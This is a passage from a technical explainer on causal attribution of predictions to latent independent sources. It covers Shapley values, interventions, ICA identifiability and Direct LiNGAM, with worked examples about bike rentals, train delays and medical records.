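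The meaning of a source also depends on which other variables are in the data. If nobody had recorded the season, the model would contain only the temperature, and its source would be $2S_1 + S_2 = 2.5$. The whole 7.5 would go to a source that looks like unusual warmth, though most of that warmth was due to summer. Janzing and colleagues compare this to three authors who write a document in turn. Someone who sees only the version that the second author passed on may credit that author with the first author's section too. They consider this dependence necessary when asking for a variable's own contribution. If a patient's records begin at age 50, a source can look like the start of an illness because the hospital has no earlier data.

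## Explaining the prediction or explaining the outcome

Even if we knew every source exactly, we could read an attribution in two ways. If a source gets 10 percentage points of a predicted cancer risk, this could mean that it raised the model's prediction by 10 points or that it raised the patient's actual risk by 10 points. The first claim follows from a short derivation with few assumptions, but the second needs several more assumptions, mostly about things outside the data. Researchers who work with latent sources often move from the first claim to the second without comment.

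### When the sources cause the prediction

Suppose the observed features are a function of the sources, $X = g(S)$, which in the linear case is $X = AS$, and the model returns $f(X)$. If someone sets the sources in coalition $T$ to the values $s_T$, the other sources keep their usual distribution. With $u$ standing for their possible values, the expected prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{do}(S_T = s_T)] = \int f(g(s_T, u))\,p(u)\,du.$$

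Because the sources are jointly independent, observing the same values leaves $p(u)$ unchanged too, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid S_T = s_T] = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{do}(S_T = s_T)].$$

Every term in the Shapley formula is therefore the result of an intervention.

This derivation doesn't involve the outcome $Y$. It holds even if an unmeasured gene causes both cancer and one of the sources, because the gene can affect the prediction only through $X$, and $X$ depends only on the sources. The model doesn't have to predict well either. But $g$ and $S$ must be correct, meaning that the recovered sources are the ones that produced the features, and that changing one of them changes the features in the way its signature implies. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026), which explains a change in a score by switching parts of a structural causal model from one state to another, has similar requirements.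 They include modularity, which means that replacing one equation leaves the others intact, and noise terms that are independent and mean the same thing in both states.

A claim about the program alone requires fewer causal assumptions than a claim about the outcome. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) point out in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* that an algorithm's inputs cause its output no matter how the real variables affect one another. They explain why one person's score changed between two dates, treating the change of model as a player alongside the changes in the inputs. For linear models, an input's share is its change times the average of its old and new coefficients. The model's share is the sum, over all inputs, of the change in each input's coefficient times the average of that input's old and new values.

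They applied this to 595 American heads of household whose earnings appeared in surveys in 1976 and 1982. About 76% of the growth in average log earnings came from the changed coefficients and 24% from the changed inputs, mostly years of work experience. For example, the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26, which lowered predicted log earnings by 0.17 for anyone who did white-collar work in both years.

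Budhathoki and colleagues explained predicted earnings because they found it difficult to establish a causal graph for actual earnings. Their appendix has a separate method for real outcomes, which requires the causal graph, all the structural equations, and the ability to work out every noise value from the observed data. Yet they defend the survey results with economic history, such as the move of many blue-collar workers into badly paid white-collar jobs in the 1970s. That history may well be right, but it is about actual earnings, and the attribution explains the difference between two regression models.

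Hidden causes can still distort an explanation of the prediction if the explanation uses variables other than the model's own inputs. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, study image classifiers. The inputs are pixels, but users want explanations in terms of features such as beaks or lung findings. They assume that the true label causes these features, the features cause the pixels, and the pixels cause the prediction. If the explanation omits a relevant feature, that feature may be a hidden common cause of an included feature and the prediction.

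Sani and colleagues simulated black-and-white images containing bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier whose output depended only on the horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles appeared more often in images with a horizontal bar. When the horizontal bar was left out of the list of features, triangles were still associated with the prediction, so an ordinary importance measure would have scored them as important. A causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction. It also found that triangles and the prediction only shared a cause missing from the list.

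They also work through a Shapley example in which the output contains the product of two features, $\mu_0 Z_1 Z_3$. If the explanation omits $Z_3$, a patient with an average value of $Z_1$ gets an attribution of 0 for it, when the correct value is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_0\,\text{Cov}(Z_1, Z_3)$. This error vanishes if the two features are independent. The same applies to sources when there are fewer of them than features, as in the Vanderbilt model, because the sources cannot then reproduce all the variation in the features. If the model being explained uses the features, the leftover variation must also be independent of the sources.

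A cause of a prediction can be an effect of the outcome. In Sani and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs was among the likely causes of the classifier's prediction of pneumonia. Their graph assumes that pneumonia causes the fluid, so this result is not evidence that the fluid causes pneumonia. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* includes a similar case, in which $X$ causes $M$, $M$ causes $Y$, and a model predicts $X$ from $M$ and $Y$. Ordinary SHAP gives 0.219 to $M$ and 0.139 to $Y$. Causal Shapley values give zero to $Y$ but 0.357 to $M$, although $M$ doesn't cause $X$ either. The model uses $M$ regardless of which interventional value function is chosen to explain it.

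### When the sources cause the outcome

Let $U$ stand for everything that affects the outcome apart from the sources, so that $Y = h(S, U)$. If $U$ is independent of $S$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[h(s, U) \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[h(s, U)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(S = s)].$$

The first step substitutes the known values of the sources. The second holds because $U$ and $S$ are independent, so conditioning on $S$ does not change the distribution of $U$. The third holds because intervening on the sources changes neither $h$ nor the distribution of $U$.

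The outcome must also not cause any of the features. If it did, those features would depend partly on $U$, and so would the sources that an algorithm recovers from them.

Independence among the sources plays no part in these three steps. It becomes necessary only when a coalition fixes some sources and leaves others to vary, as the Shapley formula requires. And it doesn't imply that $U$ is independent of $S$. Let $H$ be how much a patient has smoked, which nobody recorded, and let all the variables be differences from their averages:

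$$S_1 = H + E, \qquad Y = H + S_2.$$

Here $S_1$ is the yellowness of the patient's fingers, $S_2$ is asbestos exposure, $Y$ is lung damage, and $E$ is whatever else stains fingers. $H$, $E$ and $S_2$ are independent, so $S_1$ and $S_2$ are too. If $H$ and $E$ have the same distribution, then by symmetry someone who sees only their sum should expect half of it to come from smoking. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_1 = s_1, S_2 = s_2] = \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(S_1 = s_1, S_2 = s_2)] = s_2.$$

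For a patient with $s_1 = 4$ and $s_2 = 1$, the best possible model predicts 3, and the Shapley attribution assigns 2 of that to yellow fingers. This correctly explains the prediction, because bleaching the patient's fingers would lower it by 2, but bleaching would not affect the lungs. Improving the model or collecting more records would not help, because the model already predicts as well as possible from these two sources.

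Barbero-Mota and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. Their condition on confounding is weaker than usual, as they say, because a hidden variable that affects many features can be recovered as a separate source. If smoking had affected many features in the record, an algorithm might have recovered it. Their assumptions do justify a causal reading of the outcome. They credit this to the independence of the predictors, but independence alone justifies only the claim about the prediction.

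The choice of outcome also matters. Strobl's *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* defines it as a diagnosis, which may vary somewhat between doctors. Strobl defends the assumption that the diagnosis causes none of the features by noting that laboratory values, images and similar data usually come before it. The assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis but much less so for the disease, which can change a patient's blood long before a doctor diagnoses it. If a disease produces an abnormal blood test and the test leads to the diagnosis, the test's source causes the diagnosis but not the disease.

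The two claims therefore have different requirements:

| Condition | Does the claim about the prediction need it? | Does the claim about the outcome need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are jointly independent | Yes | Yes |
| The recovered sources are the ones that produced the features | Yes | Yes |
| Changing one source leaves the other sources and the equations as they were | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever the sources leave out of the features is independent of them | Yes, if the model uses it | Yes, if it affects the outcome |
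| No hidden variable affects both a source and the outcome | No | Yes |
| The outcome causes none of the features | No | Yes |
| The way records entered the data has not linked the sources to other causes of the outcome | No | Yes |
| The model's predictions are close to the true expected outcome given the sources | No | Yes |

Researchers can check the first and last conditions fairly directly with the data they have. Checking the others depends largely on knowing how the records came about.

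### Retraining a model or keeping the old one

To get a model that takes sources as input, a researcher can either train a new model $H(S)$ on source expressions and known outcomes, as the Vanderbilt group did, or keep an existing model $f$ and feed it the features that the sources would produce, $f(As)$.

When there are as many sources as features and the decomposition is perfect, a record's features and its source values determine each other, so $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$. If $f$ and a new model fitted to the sources have both learned this function exactly, they give the same attributions to the sources. Real models don't learn it exactly, so the choice between them depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know why its software flagged a patient has to keep $f$, because a new model might arrive at the same prediction in a different way. Someone looking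 for the causes of a disease can use a new model, because they have no reason to preserve the mistakes in $f$.

With fewer sources than features, keeping the old model leaves a remainder. The record is then $x = As + r$, where $r$ is the part that the sources cannot reproduce, and

$$f(x) - \text{baseline} = \bigl[f(As) - \text{baseline}\bigr] + \bigl[f(x) - f(As)\bigr].$$

The source attributions add up only to the first bracket. In the bike example, suppose an algorithm finds only the first source, which has signature $(1, 2)$. On the day with $S_1 = 1$, this source alone would produce the features $(1, 2)$, but the actual features were $(1, 2.5)$. The model returns 6 for $(1, 2)$ and 7.5 for $(1, 2.5)$, so the source gets 6 and the other 1.5 is not attributed to any source found. One can show this 1.5 as a separate bar or make the remainder $r$ an additional player, which is better if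 $f$ is nonlinear and $r$ interacts with the sources.

After retraining, the attributions always add up to the new model's prediction minus its baseline, so no remainder shows how much of the record the sources leave out. The missing information can only make the predictions less accurate, and a reader can't see that from one patient's chart.

de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, gave an early example of keeping the old model. They wanted to explain image classifiers in terms of a few meaningful factors instead of thousands of pixels. An encoder turns an image $x$ into factors $z(x)$, and a decoder turns factors back into an image $\tilde{x}(z)$. To value a coalition, they keep its factors, take the remaining factors from another image $x'$, decode the mixture and run the original classifier on it:

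$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f\bigl(\tilde{x}(z_T(x), z_{\bar{T}}(x'))\bigr)\bigr].$$

The method was tested on classifiers with known rules, one of which sorted images of simple shapes by the number of white pixels in the top half. The attributions went mainly to the shape's vertical position and size and hardly at all to its orientation or horizontal position, as they should. A heat map of pixels could not have separated the shape's size from its form.

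A second rule detected whether a handwritten digit contained a closed hole. The factor for the digit's identity mattered most, which again makes sense. But the encoder had mixed stroke thickness with hole size, and sevens with nines, and de Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge that this can slightly corrupt the explanation. The decoder is only approximate, so the attributions add up to the classifier's output for the reconstructed image, not the original. This gap disappears with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and can be reversed exactly. All these experiments concern what makes a classifier respond, and de Mijolla and colleagues don't claim they show more.

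### Setting a source that nobody can observe

Both derivations refer to do$(S = s)$, although nobody can observe a source, let alone set it. The dispatcher's way around this, adding a freshly drawn delay to the inherited one, is what Janzing and colleagues call a structure-preserving intervention. In general, one observes the feature's parents, draws a new value $s'_j$ from the usual distribution of the source, and sets the feature to

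$$X_j = f_j(pa_j, s'_j).$$

If the second train has inherited 10 minutes and the dispatcher draws 3, it leaves 13 minutes late. When the dispatcher makes a new draw every day, the delays of the three trains keep their usual joint distribution, because the second train's delay is still half of the first train's plus an amount drawn from the distribution of $S_2$. Because the draws are random, any association between them and the third train's delay must be causal, as in a randomized trial. The dispatcher needs to know only the distribution of $S_2$ and the equation for the second train, not the actual value of $S_2$.

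An ordinary intervention, do$(X_2 = 13)$, would instead set the delay to 13 regardless of what happened to the first train. Janzing and colleagues accept that both kinds of influence are real. By the ordinary standard, the driver of a bank's money transporter has a large influence on the bank's revenue, since the driver could steal the money. But nobody would list the driver among the factors behind last year's revenue unless thefts happened. Any thefts that did happen would enter the model as a source.

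This definition works if each source belongs to one feature's equation. In the Vanderbilt model, no source corresponds to a single feature, so there is no single variable to set. One would have to change every feature in the source's signature at once, or identify what the source is in the world and change that.

The quantity that Janzing and colleagues attribute is also different from a patient's prediction. A feature's intrinsic causal contribution is the amount of uncertainty about the target that knowing its source removes:

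$$\psi(X_n \mid S_T) - \psi(X_n \mid S_j, S_T),$$

where $\psi$ can be the variance or the entropy. It depends on which other sources $S_T$ one already knows, so they take the Shapley average. They use uncertainty because they want a typical contribution, and deviations from the mean average out to zero. In the 2024 version of the paper, Janzing and colleagues show that for linear models this reduces to a simple analysis of variance. If the standard deviations of the three trains' own delays are 10, 4 and 2 minutes, the variance of the third train's total delay is

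$$0.25 \times 100 + 16 + 4 = 45.$$

So the first train contributes 25 to the variance, the second 16 and the third 4. A train that is always exactly 10 minutes late contributes nothing, and Janzing and colleagues would treat its constant delay as a flaw in the timetable.

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, draw a similar idea from genetics. They ask how much a person would differ from a non-identical twin raised in exactly the same environment but with a fresh draw of genes. In a structural causal model, this means redrawing one source while holding the others fixed. In the train example, their measure gives the same shares of the variance as the Shapley average. The two measures differ when sources interact, because Gao and Zhao count an interaction in full for every source involved, while the Shapley average splits it among them.

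Strobl regards the sources as interventions that have already occurred in nature, since their values are random and nothing in the model causes them. In this respect they resemble the coin flip in a randomized trial, but unlike the coin flip, they can be related to unmeasured causes of the outcome, as the example with yellow fingers shows.

### Strobl's counterfactual patient

*Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* starts from how doctors reason. A man's wife dies in a car accident, and he becomes depressed, starts drinking and develops cirrhosis. He also mentions that his grandmother had depression. The doctor concludes that the wife's death is the root cause, because nothing else in the story caused it and because it makes him much more likely than a typical person to develop cirrhosis. The grandmother's depression has no earlier cause either, but it hardly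 changes the probability of cirrhosis.

To turn this into a formula, take a patient with source values $s$ and choose a set $V$ of sources. Keep the patient's other values, $s_W$, and replace those in $V$ with random draws from the population. The effect of the set is

$$\Phi_V(s) = P(D = 1 \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_{S_V}\bigl[P(D = 1 \mid s_W, S_V)\bigr].$$

$\Phi$ is the patient's probability of disease minus the average probability if the sources in $V$ had been those of a typical person. Doctors may imagine different typical people, depending on which sources they put in $V$. Strobl therefore takes the change in $\Phi$ when a source is added to $V$ and averages it over all choices of $V$, which gives that source's Shapley value.

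Strobl derives the formula in two ways, and both give the same numbers. The first uses the standard counterfactual, which keeps the patient's values and then intervenes on some of the sources. The second uses a backtracking counterfactual, which leaves the equations unchanged and attributes differences in the counterfactual world to different source values. Strobl chooses a version in which the counterfactual patient has the same source values as the real one, since doctors work from the facts they have.

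Strobl places these numbers on the third rung of Pearl's ladder, but they don't measure the usual third-rung quantity, the probability that a patient who fell ill would have stayed healthy without a given source. Suppose half the population has a source, and the disease affects 40% of the people who have it and 20% of those who don't. For a patient who has the source, its contribution is 10 percentage points, the difference between 40% and the population average of 30%. Of 100 people with the source, 40 fall ill, and 20 of the same 100 would have fallen ill without it. If those 20 are all among the 40, half of the ill people owe their illness to the source. If none of them are, all 40 do. The probability is therefore between 50% and 100%, and these data cannot narrow it down.

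The formula avoids this problem because it never uses the fact that the patient fell ill. It averages over the outcome's own source instead of inferring what that source was. If the conditions in the table hold, both of its terms are probabilities under interventions, which belong to the second rung. The result is still useful, but 10 points is neither the chance that the source made this patient ill nor the 20-point effect of having the source instead of not having it. A trial statistician would expect Barbero-Mota and colleagues' term "individual treatment effect" to mean something closer to the 20.

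The total score is $P(D \mid s) - P(D)$, so it depends on how common the disease is, although Strobl writes that it does not. If the disease becomes more common because a harmful source becomes more common, a patient whose own risk has not changed gets a lower total.

### Roots depend on what is measured

A source has no causes inside the model, which says little about whether it has causes outside it. In the bike example, leaving out the season moved its credit to the temperature. Janzing and colleagues show that the same happens in a chain in which $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$ if nobody records $X$. Leaving out the first train, for instance, gives

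$$X_2 = \tilde{S}_2, \qquad X_3 = \tilde{S}_2 + S_3, \qquad \text{where } \tilde{S}_2 = 0.5\,S_1 + S_2.$$

On the day when $S_1 = 20$ and $S_2 = 6$, the second train's own contribution rises from 6 minutes to 16. Its contribution to the variance rises from 16 to 41. If the second train only ever passed on the first train's delay, it would go from no credit to all the credit that the first train had.

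Other changes to the list of variables are less serious. Adding a variable that exactly copies another changes nothing, since its source is constant. Leaving out a variable in the middle of a chain merges its source with that of the next variable. The other contributions stay the same in linear models but can change when sources interact, because the Shapley value averages over fewer combinations after the merge.

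Gao and Zhao prove a more general result for their own measure. Suppose a set of variables includes all its measured causes, and researchers then measure further variables without uncovering any hidden common causes. The credit the set had before equals the credit that the set and its newly measured causes have together afterward. So when hospitals start recording an earlier cause, the credit it receives is subtracted from the credit of the variables it affects.

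This only works if the omitted variable acts through a single recorded one. Suppose the first train also delayed the third directly, because passengers were changing between them. Leaving out the first train would then make it a hidden common cause. The sources of the second and third trains would be dependent, and the delay attributed to the second train would include some that it never passed on. Nobody can tell from the attributions whether this has happened.

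Barbero-Mota and colleagues write that the true root causes of most diseases, such as genes or the environment, are upstream of anything in the medical record, and only their effects are visible. A "root cause" found in hospital data is therefore the earliest disturbance those data can show. Two hospitals that record different things could correctly name different root causes for the same patient.

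### Same data, different equations

Measuring more variables would not settle every disagreement, because contributions also depend on the structural equations, and different equations can produce identical data. Gao and Zhao give an example with two features that each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and an outcome $Y = X_1 X_2$. Three sets of equations fit:

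| Equations for the features | Outcome in terms of the sources | Shapley shares of $S_1$ and $S_2$ in the variance |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = S_1$, $X_2 = S_2$ | $Y = S_1 S_2$ | ½ and ½ |
| $X_1 = S_1$, $X_2 = X_1 S_2$ | $Y = S_2$ | 0 and 1 |
| $X_2 = S_2$, $X_1 = X_2 S_1$ | $Y = S_1$ | 1 and 0 |

In the second row, $X_1$ enters the outcome twice, once directly and once through $X_2$, and the two effects cancel.

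Even randomized experiments could not tell these models apart. If someone sets $X_1$ to 1, $X_2$ is still a fair coin flip and $Y$ equals $X_2$ in all three models. The models disagree only about whether a given individual's $X_2$ would have been different if $X_1$ had been different, and nobody can observe the same individual both ways. Gao and Zhao conclude that data generally determine such contributions only within a range. To get a single number, they assume, roughly, that an individual who would rank high under one setting of the causes would also rank high under any other.

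Janzing and colleagues found the same dependence in the example with two coin flips, and they defend it by comparing it to encryption. If a computer combines a text with a random secret key, the encrypted version is statistically unrelated to the text. Someone without the key could not show that the text contributed to the encrypted version, though it obviously did. The comparison is a good reason to think the question has an answer, but it doesn't help anyone without the key find it.

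In practice, researchers choose a form for the equations and accept the contributions that follow from it. When Janzing and colleagues take a feature's residual as its source, they assume that the feature is a function of its parents plus independent noise. The clinical researchers assume linear equations for the features. In the example with $Y = X_1 X_2$, this assumption leaves only the first row, because in a linear model a feature cannot be independent of one it affects. The first row splits the credit equally, although the data fit the other two rows just as well.

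## Recovering the sources from data

Hospitals don't record sources, so an algorithm has to work out both the signatures $A$ and the source expressions $S$ from the observed features $X$. Without further assumptions, $X$ doesn't determine $A$ and $S$, because each record has at least as many unknown source values as known features, and the weights are unknown too. An algorithm can recover both if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve.

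### Centring, whitening and rotating

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce ICA with the example of a cocktail party. Two people talk at once, and two microphones in different places each record a weighted sum of their voices. The weights depend on the microphones' positions, which the analyst doesn't know. ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone. In the medical version, the features correspond to the recordings and the sources to the voices.

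We can work through the bike example by hand, with $X_1 = S_1$ as the season and $X_2 = 2S_1 + S_2$ as the temperature. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that each source is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The algorithm receives only the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ for each day, which is equally likely to be (1, 3), (1, 1), (−1, −1) or (−1, −3).

The first step, centring, subtracts each feature's mean, which here is already zero. The second, whitening, replaces the features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes it as turning the cloud of data points until its main directions line up with the axes, then stretching or shrinking each axis to the same spread. There are many ways to whiten the same data. In the example, both of these pairs are white:

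$$\bigl(X_1,\; X_2 - 2X_1\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl(X_2/\sqrt5,\; \sqrt5\,(X_1 - 0.4X_2)\bigr).$$

The first pair is the true sources and the second isn't, but we can't tell them apart by their correlations. Any two white versions of the data differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. This is why *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as solving half of the problem. With $n$ sources, we still have to find $n(n-1)/2$ angles, or about two million for the 2,000 sources of the Vanderbilt model.

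The third step finds the rotation, using the fact that independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If we turn the true sources by 45 degrees, we get

$$R_1 = (S_1 + S_2)/\sqrt2, \qquad R_2 = (S_1 - S_2)/\sqrt2.$$

The rotated signals are still uncorrelated, but exactly one of them is zero every day, so they are not independent. An algorithm can therefore rule out this rotation.

In practice most algorithms don't test independence directly. They look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. One measure is kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is $\mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3$. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable, −2 for a coin flip and −1 for $R_1$. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$ it is

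$$-2\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta),$$

which is farthest from zero when $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, where the combination is a single source or its negative. After finding one source, the algorithm looks for the next among the directions uncorrelated with it.

Lasko and colleagues at Vanderbilt used FastICA, a popular algorithm of this kind. It starts from an initial guess and improves it step by step, so it may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The researchers list this as a limitation of their model, along with small dependencies that remain between the recovered sources.

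### Why Gaussian sources cannot be recovered

ICA's guarantee is an identifiability theorem, which describes what we could learn from unlimited data. Suppose $X = AS$ without measurement noise, $A is square and invertible, and the sources are jointly independent with at most one of them Gaussian. Then the distribution of $X$ determines $A$ except for the order, scale and sign of its columns. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and give a short proof for sources with smooth densities.

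With two sources the proof takes a few lines. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the logarithms of the two source densities, and suppose that a rotation by $\theta$ gives components $y_1$ and $y_2$ that are also independent. The log-density of independent components is a sum of one function of $y_1$ and one function of $y_2$, so its mixed second derivative must be zero. Working out that derivative in terms of the sources gives

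$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\bigl[g_2''(s_2) - g_1''(s_1)\bigr] = 0 \quad\text{for all } s_1, s_2.$$

Either $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs, or $g_1''(s_1)$ equals $g_2''(s_2)$ for all values of the two sources. In the second case, both second derivatives must be constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, which means the variable is Gaussian. A wrong rotation can therefore be mistaken for the correct one only if both sources are Gaussian.

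If both are Gaussian with variance 1, their joint density depends only on $s_1^2 + s_2^2$. The data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and every rotation fits equally well. The attributions do change. Take the day with $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = 0.5$ and the prediction $f = 6S_1 + 3S_2 = 7.5$. After a 45-degree rotation, $R_1 = 1.5/\sqrt2$ and $R_2 = 0.5/\sqrt2$, and the prediction in terms of the new components is

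$$f = \tfrac{9}{\sqrt2}\,R_1 + \tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\,R_2.$$

The attributions are now 6.75 and 0.75 instead of 6 and 1.5. A rotation of about 27 degrees makes them 7.5 and 0.

That last rotation has a causal interpretation. Its first component is the temperature divided by $\sqrt5$, as in the second whitened pair above. It corresponds to a model in which the temperature causes the season:

$$X_1 = 0.4\,X_2 + \text{an independent remainder}.$$

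With Gaussian data this absurd model fits exactly as well as the true one, and it gives the temperature's source all the credit.

If only a few of many sources are Gaussian, the others can still be identified. Rotating the Gaussian sources among themselves changes their individual attributions but not their total. Sources that are merely close to Gaussian can be recovered in theory, but the algorithm's objective is then almost flat as the rotation angle changes, so chance variation in the sample can easily shift the best angle.

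Medical data seem to have non-Gaussian sources. Lasko and colleagues report that their source expressions are sparse, meaning that most patients barely express most sources, and that some have long tails in both directions. Such distributions are far from Gaussian, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because an algorithm that searches for non-Gaussian directions will tend to find them.

### Scale, sign and order

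An analyst can't learn the scale or the sign of a source from the data, but neither affects the attributions. If we flip the sign of $S_1$, its value on the example day becomes −1 and its coefficient becomes −6, so it still gets 6. The same holds for a nonlinear outcome model, provided it makes the same predictions after the change. (A model that penalizes large coefficients may not, since their size depends on the scale of the sources. Putting all sources on one scale, as the Vanderbilt group did, at least makes the penalty the same for all.)

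The sign does affect how people read a source. Lasko and colleagues choose it so that the largest element of each signature is positive, but a reader can still be misled about which patients express the source. In the bike example, the second source affects only the temperature, but computing its value also requires the season, because $S_2 = X_2 - 2X_1$. A day with $X_1 = 1$ and an average temperature has $S_2 = -2$, even though temperature is the only feature in the signature. Similarly, in the Vanderbilt model, Lasko and colleagues found that a record matching one of the cancer signatures in everything except the cancer billing codes gets a negative expression of that source, where a clinician reading the signature would probably expect a weak positive one.

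The order of the sources is also arbitrary. This doesn't affect a chart of attributions, but naming a feature as the root cause requires knowing which feature each source enters. LiNGAM determines this match by assuming that the causal graph has no loops.

The method uses the inverse of the mixing matrix, $W = A^{-1} = I - B$, whose rows show how to compute each source from the features. Suppose ICA returns the rows of $W$ for the bike example in the wrong order and on arbitrary scales:

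$$\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A feature always enters the formula for its own source, so the correct order can't have a zero on the diagonal. We therefore swap the rows, and then divide each row by its diagonal element, because in $I - B$ those elements are all 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = I - W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

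The season affects the temperature with a coefficient of 2, but not the reverse. If they had affected each other, $W$ would have had no zeros and either order would have been possible.

Estimates from real data are never exactly zero. Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011) explain in *DirectLiNGAM* that the original algorithm instead looks for the order that keeps the diagonal elements as far from zero as possible. When there are many variables, it then sets the smallest coefficients to zero until the graph has no loops. Both steps depend on the features' units. With realistic sample sizes, changing a laboratory value from grams to milligrams could change the estimated causal order, even though the units don't affect what causes what.

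### Direct LiNGAM

Shimizu and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the initial guess and the search for the right order. It first looks for a variable that none of the others causes. To test a candidate, it regresses each of the other variables on the candidate and checks whether the residuals, the parts the regression leaves unexplained, are independent of the candidate.

In the bike example, regressing the temperature on the season gives a slope of 2 and leaves $S_2$, which is independent of the season. Regressing the season on the temperature gives a slope of 0.4 and leaves $0.2S_1 - 0.4S_2$. With the coin-flip sources, the four kinds of day look like this:

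| Temperature | Residual of the season |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −0.6 |
| −3 | 0.2 |

The residual is uncorrelated with the temperature, as it always is after a regression, but the temperature determines it exactly, so the season must come first. More generally, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that two weighted sums of independent sources can't be independent of each other if they share a non-Gaussian source. If the candidate has causes, its own source appears both in the candidate and in the residual of at least one of those causes.

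The algorithm then subtracts the first variable's effect from all the others and repeats the search on the remainders. In the train example, it finds the first train and removes its effect, leaving $S_2$ for the second train and $S_2 + S_3$ for the third. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the remainders form another LiNGAM with the same causal order. The second round therefore finds the second train, and subtracting its effect leaves $S_3$. After one round per variable, the algorithm has every source, already matched to its feature.

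The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right answer if the model is exactly true and the sample is infinite. In a finite sample, no residual is perfectly independent, so the algorithm chooses the variable that comes closest. If it makes a mistake early on, it subtracts the wrong quantity from all the remaining variables, and the error spreads to later steps. Independence can be measured in different ways. According to *Redefining the Shortest Path Problem Formulation of the Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model* (2024), the standard software uses a pairwise likelihood ratio, which is much faster than the earlier kernel-based measures.

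Direct LiNGAM is slow with many variables because the computation grows with the cube of their number. In their paper on patient-specific root causes, Strobl and Lasko describe one of two changes that speed it up as follows. Each variable's dependence score is a sum of squares, so it can only grow as the algorithm makes more comparisons. The algorithm can therefore update only the variable with the lowest score so far, and stop once the lowest-scoring variable has completed all its comparisons. This finds the same variable as the original method and made the algorithm about 1.5 to 3 times faster.

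The second change, which saves much more time, is to drop every variable that shows no dependence on the diagnosis before each round, because only sources that affect the diagnosis matter for the attributions. With both changes, the method was about 4.5 times as fast as the original for 10 variables and 261 times as fast for 100 variables, with 100 records in each case. For 1,000 variables and 10,000 records, it took about 25 minutes.

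Dropping variables can remove sources that affect the diagnosis only in combination, because each one alone may be statistically independent of it. In the earlier example where the outcome is the product of two coin flips, the local method would discard both causes before it began. Strobl and Lasko exclude such cases by assuming that no effects cancel out exactly and that the model is logistic, meaning the sources add up on the log-odds scale.

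### Nonlinear relations between the features

In the clinical procedure, the model that predicts the outcome from the sources can be a random forest or anything else, but ICA and LiNGAM both require the features to be linear in the sources. Lasko and colleagues found that their two tree-based outcome models ranked malignant nodules above benign ones about 79% of the time, against 76% for a linear model, and inferred that the causal network contained nonlinear effects. If the sources affect cancer nonlinearly, they probably also have nonlinear effects on some of the thousands of laboratory values and billing codes used as features.

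To see what can go wrong, change the bike example so that the temperature depends on the square of the season variable:

$$X_1 = S_1, \qquad X_2 = S_1^2 - 1 + S_2, \qquad f = 3X_2.$$

Suppose $S_1$ is symmetric around zero with variance 1. On a day with $S_1 = 2$ and $S_2 = 0.5$, the prediction is 10.5, of which the first source contributes 9 and the second 1.5. A linear regression of either feature on the other has a slope of zero, so Direct LiNGAM would subtract nothing, treat the temperature itself as the second source, and attribute the entire 10.5 to it.

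Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*, replace the linear equations with

$$X_i = m_i(PA_i) + S_i\,\sigma_i(PA_i).$$

The function $m_i$ is the average of the feature given its direct causes, and $\sigma_i$ is how far the feature typically deviates from that average. "Heteroscedastic" means that the size of the deviations varies. Both functions can be nonlinear. The source is the deviation divided by its typical size. If a blood value is 12 and similar patients average 10, the source is 2 when such patients typically deviate by 1, but 0.5 when they typically deviate by 4.

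Computing this takes two regressions, one of the feature on its causes and one of the absolute deviations on the same causes. Strobl and Lasko calculate the deviations on records that weren't used to fit the first regression, because if it overfit the records it was fitted to, their deviations would look too small.

The model belongs to a family in which each member allows something the linear one doesn't:

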